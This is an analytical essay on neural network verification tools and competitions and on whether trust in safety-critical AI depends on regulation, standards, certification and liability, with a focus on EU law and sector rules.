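In the comparison between tools, the Python version of a verifier called Marabou reported counterexamples to four properties that hold, and its result for one of them contradicted the result from Marabou itself. This bears on the 1979 critique by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who doubted that proofs would give anyone confidence in programs. With automatic verifiers, confidence depends largely on the verifier, which is also a program and can be wrong, so running several on the same specification is a sensible precaution.

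### The verification competition

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares the verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024, when eight teams took part (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). In 2025 it came third of seven with 1,228 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1,567 and NeuralSAT with 1,430. Under the main scoring rule it gave no wrong answers that year, whereas NeuralSAT gave five.

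In 2026 PyRAT came third again, this time among 13 tools, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, while PyRAT has been under development for seven years.

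CEA-List helped to pay for the 2025 competition, and one of CAISAR's developers was among the organisers in 2026. But the organisers run every tool themselves and publish the results, so the ranking is still better evidence than a developer's own tests. PyRAT consistently ranks near the top. Lemesle and colleagues say that it does particularly well on problems with few inputs and falls behind on larger ones such as pictures.

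The competition's 2026 problem format also begins to address CAISAR's criticism of narrow properties by allowing several networks in one property. PyRAT now supports this format.

### How far the analogy holds

For control systems, Terrier's analogy is fairly good. ACAS Xu is completely specified by a table that lists the permitted advice for each situation, so the network's advice only has to always match the table. Airbus used PyRAT to verify versions of the networks compressed to 8-bit whole numbers. It then built a hybrid system that uses a network only where PyRAT has verified it, and proposed a way to certify that system. Ordinary engineering software has also begun to include such checks. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows users of its 2026 toolbox how to run them.

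The ten well-known properties specify much less than the table does. For example, they don't require mirror-image situations to lead to mirror-image advice. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tested this missing requirement and found that where the networks had originally advised "clear of conflict", the answer matched in only 89.7% of cases.

Size is a further difficulty. The largest network in the 2025 and 2026 competitions has 138 million parameters, and some of the problems set for it change only one pixel. Many industrial image classifiers are no larger than this network, but Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) attributes the problem partly to the memory that verifiers need, and proposes verifying a network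 in pieces.

Parameter counts probably understate the gap, because language models use an architecture called the transformer, which is harder to analyse than a plain ReLU network. The researchers who supplied transformers for the 2023 competition cut them down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters to make them manageable. The later competitions reused these networks, which classified only about 60% of their pictures correctly.

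Better tools may close much of this gap, and AI is now speeding up their development. But faster tools don't remove a weakness in the analogy. The people who proved programs correct usually had a specification, such as the rule that two flight guidance channels must never steer together, and a pedestrian detector has none. Local robustness is a poor substitute. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust, and PyRAT could quickly prove it. Even for a good detector, the proofs cover only slight variations of the pictures that someone happened to choose, not pictures of a new street.

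Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that researchers proved 83 of 149 small GPU programs correct and exposed 38 bugs. Such work may ease Terrier's concern about the calculation libraries that networks run on, but a correct library can still run a network that overlooks pedestrians. Developers of perception systems will therefore still need tests, monitoring and other evidence alongside their proofs, and someone will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

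## Whether trust needs regulation and standards

Terrier thinks regulation and standards should settle how much evidence is enough. The title of his 2023 paper, *No Trust without regulation!*, states the claim, but he never sets it out as an argument. Pieced together from the paper and the slides, his argument is roughly that nobody can certify any level of safety without a standard to certify it against, and that standards for AI need a regulation behind them. Without certification, people won't trust AI in critical uses, and industry won't be able to deploy it there.

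The claim about standards is nearly true by definition, since an examiner needs some criterion, but that criterion doesn't have to be a published standard. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one way to comply, so an applicant can propose different criteria and argue for them. Standards are necessary mainly for practical reasons, because arguing for different criteria is slow and each applicant has to start again.

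Terrier's step from standards to regulation is weaker. He writes that machine learning raises the question of qualification standards "and therefore of regulations adapted to AI", but doesn't explain why new standards would call for new regulations. Standards don't have to come from regulators, since private bodies wrote both DO-178C and the car industry's ISO 26262. A regulation can, however, oblige companies to comply, and in the EU it also gives them a reason to follow standards. If a high-risk AI system conforms to a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding legal requirements.

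The claim about trust is empirical, so cases can test it.

### Acceptability and qualification

Terrier separates two kinds of trust. The first is acceptability, or whether users and society are content with what a system does. It covers fairness, transparency, ethics and explanations for the user, such as why a car just braked. The second is whether engineers can qualify or certify the system for a given use, which depends on safety, reliability, cybersecurity, robustness, uncertainty and traceability. He also includes interpretability here, meaning an understanding of the system's internal behaviour that lets people predict what it will do, such as when a car will fail to brake.

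He considers the two interdependent but says the engineering view predominates in setting up qualification and certification for critical systems. He gives little argument for this, but his example of the Tesla crash in Florida supports it, because the driver had accepted Autopilot too readily. Users can trust an unsafe system, and a good explanation may make them trust it more.

In a 2022 workshop paper, Braunschweig and colleagues instead describe trust as a mix of technological factors, such as robustness, and sociological ones, such as reputation or a label from a trusted third party. A certificate would then be partly a social signal, which has value only if the technical evidence behind it is good.

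### The weld inspector

Renault's weld classifier is the best test in Terrier's own work, because the factory's quality managers didn't trust it even though it performed very well. Renault had chosen a neural network because people without software training could teach it. The tool was only meant to assist a human operator, but the welds were on the chassis and affected the car's safety.

Braunschweig and colleagues call this "a hard issue of acceptability", yet they responded with engineering evidence. The people who had to accept the system were professionals whose job was to ask for proof of quality. So the two kinds of trust overlap more than Terrier's division suggests.

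The robustness tests produced curves showing how the classifier's error grew as the pictures got worse, but Braunschweig and colleagues left open how to relate these curves to the factory's quality requirement. Suppose a curve shows that errors double when the picture gets 30% darker. A manager still needs to know three things the curve doesn't show: how often the factory's lighting drops that far, how many bad welds would get through, and how many are too many.

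One of the explanation methods, occlusion, covers parts of a picture in turn and records how the network's output changes. Braunschweig and colleagues hoped that seeing which part of the weld mattered would convince the quality manager that the network based its decisions on the right observation. Occlusion would certainly help expose a network that relied on the background, but a network that uses the right part of the picture can still give the wrong answer. Braunschweig and colleagues tested about a dozen explanation methods across the programme and concluded that none was a full solution.

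The case supports Terrier in that good accuracy did not create trust, and the managers lacked an agreed criterion for judging the rest of the evidence. It also counts against him, because no law or outside authority was an obstacle. An internal company standard might have been enough.

European law would not have helped much either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act and narrowed its definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes systems that serve only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". This exclusion may not apply to the inspection tool, since checking chassis welds is related to safety. But the tool probably falls outside the Act's high-risk duties anyway, because it never becomes part of the car.

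Regulation might matter more for components that a company buys, because a law can oblige the supplier to answer questions about them. Braunschweig and colleagues mention smart cameras whose suppliers don't disclose the source code or training data. They expected the programme to help carmakers mainly by giving them good questions to ask the supplier.

### Driverless cars without prior approval

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a model before sale. Those standards include no test of how well software drives. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was nevertheless selling more than 250,000 rides a week by spring 2025. Its passengers evidently trust a critical AI system without the kind of certificate Terrier has in mind.

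Terrier doesn't discuss these cars, though his slides describe countries outside Europe as still at the stage of recommendations. He could reply that the cars do face some regulation. California requires permits, and in October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, a Waymo competitor, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year. This suggests that trust without certification can be lost quickly, although Waymo kept its passengers.

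He could also reply that passengers' trust shows only that they find the taxis acceptable. Evidence of safety came later, from miles on public roads, so the first passengers and pedestrians were part of the test. The United States has very roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, a company needs about 300 million miles without a death. A large taxi fleet can drive that far, but nobody can gather a comparable record for a reactor protection system by letting it fail.

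These are good reasons to want approval in advance for aircraft and reactors, but they don't establish the general claim. For cars, a company has won public trust through its driving record, local permits and the threat of losing those permits.

### The standards came late

In his December 2022 slides, Terrier showed harmonised standards for the AI Act arriving in December 2024. The Commission formally requested them only in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

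The first standard, EN 18286, became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 22 months after Terrier's date, and the others were still in development that month. Drafters finished the draft on risk management, for example, in December 2025, and it then went to the Commission before public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

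EN 18286 covers a provider's quality management, meaning governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and applies to every sector. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but it changes rather little for Terrier's purposes, because a company could follow it fully and still not know how many pedestrians its detector is allowed to miss.

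The delay also helped postpone the Act's high-risk duties, which cover two groups of systems. The first is AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring and safety components of critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that already need safety approval. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Omnibus moved the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

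A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without further certification, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. So some systems with learned parts will stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the Omnibus from the opposite side to Terrier. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". But even someone who wants strict rules should worry about duties that take effect before anyone has written down how to fulfil them. Terrier argued that standards need regulation, and the EU found that it also needed standards to apply its regulation, so it chose to wait for them.

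If standards are supposed to create public trust, who writes them also matters. Terrier mentions that CEA sits on the ISO and CEN-CENELEC committees. The companies that will have to comply have an obvious interest in sitting on them too. After a complaint, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed. The Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the case record accompanying a reply from the European Commission (2026).

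### Liability

Terrier mentions liability in his paper's subtitle but never discusses it in the text. His slides only list "AI liability" as one piece of a future policy. The Commission had just proposed a directive on it at the time. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so that October. Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues (2026), in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*, conclude that the EU has no general liability regime specific to AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

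The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and AI. *EU Product Liability Directive*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith, says the directive makes defects easier for claimants to prove and widens the manufacturer's duty to disclose evidence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. In September, Baird (2026) counted three that had done so and twelve more with draft legislation.

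Liability offers a partial alternative to certification. A manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to collect safety evidence even if no authority requires it. However, the directive lets courts presume a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements. This presumption can help people harmed by AI only if the requirements are precise enough for a court to recognise a breach.

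### Four sectors

Only a handful of the AI Act's articles apply directly to aviation, cars and rail, the industries Terrier writes about most. They are in a group of products that remain under their own sector's laws, which are supposed to adopt matching requirements "in due course". The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, with new AI requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028.

Terrier has said more about aeronautics than about any other sector, through his discussion of ACAS Xu and of how engineers certify conventional software. EASA, the European regulator, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists humans or works together with them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications. The European group EUROCAE WG-114 and the American group SAE G-34 are jointly writing ARP6983, a standard that should do for learned components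 what DO-178C does for conventional software. It was still a draft in 2025. Its first edition concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service, which avoids certifying a model that keeps changing.

An applicant can therefore try to certify a limited learned function, but has to agree with the authority on what evidence will count. A function that advises a pilot who can check the advice is a realistic candidate, but a network with sole control over a function whose loss would destroy the aircraft is not. The Omnibus requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures.

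**Cars.** Terrier has discussed the Tesla crash and Renault's use cases, but not the rules for approving automated cars. European authorities approve each vehicle type before it is sold, and they have already approved some automated driving systems. In December 2021 the German authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could drive by itself in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. It did so under a United Nations regulation written for such systems. In 2022 the EU added rules for fully driverless vehicles, at first only for those made in small series. Under these rules, authorities examine the manufacturer's safety case, audit its safety management and test the vehicle.

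The German approval goes against the strict form of Terrier's thesis. Modern driving systems almost certainly use learned perception, but the industry's specification for AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, appeared in December 2024, three years after the approval. The authority could approve the system without a standard for the network inside because it judged how the whole car behaved within narrow conditions. It did rely on a regulation, though, so the case fits the title of Terrier's paper better than it fits his claim about AI standards.

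Terrier's example from the energy sector is the detector of broken mooring lines for Technip Energies. He reports proofs about its neural network but does not report that any authority has accepted it. His remarks on nuclear power concern conventional software, and he has not said how a reactor operator should certify a neural network.

The AI Act's list of sensitive uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and heating, so those duties begin in December 2027. National regulators still oversee nuclear safety and examine each installation. The British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024, but these are not a standard that a system can be certified against. For now, AI that helps with inspection or maintenance planning is much easier to justify than AI in a reactor's protection system, where operators have simpler equipment that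 they already know how to qualify.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a harmonised standard gives them no presumption of conformity. Defence ministries and their procurement agencies decide what evidence they accept, and they publish less of it. In his slides, Terrier quotes Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, who asked in 2019 for AI that was robust, explainable and "tomorrow certified". He adds no proposal for defence himself. Since the state both buys these systems and judges the evidence for them, certification could build trust among soldiers and commanders, but outsiders would struggle to check it.

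### "Fairly quickly", and the third winter

In 2023 Terrier wrote that the engineering of dependable AI was in its infancy, but that it seemed possible to adapt existing safety engineering to it "fairly quickly". He gave no date, so nobody can judge the prediction strictly. Methods did arrive quickly. CEA-List reported that Confiance.ai presented its end-to-end methodology and catalogue of tools in March 2024, and the car industry had its AI specification by the end of that year. Agreed criteria for accepting a system have taken much longer, so Terrier seems to have been about right on the engineering but too optimistic about the institutions.

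His warning of a third AI winter seems to have held up less well. One of his slides reads "Winter is coming…" and lists trust and sustainability as the challenges. Braunschweig and colleagues described five "walls" that AI might crash into: trust, energy, safety, human interaction and "inhumanity", by which they meant machines' lack of common sense and causal reasoning. They thought any one of these could halt progress.

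These were warnings about what might happen without precautions, but funding and use have grown enormously since 2022 even though the problems of trust remain unsolved. Most of that growth came from chatbots, coding tools and other products that companies can sell without a safety authority's approval. A lack of certification can hold back AI only where someone has the power to reject it, as Renault's quality managers did.
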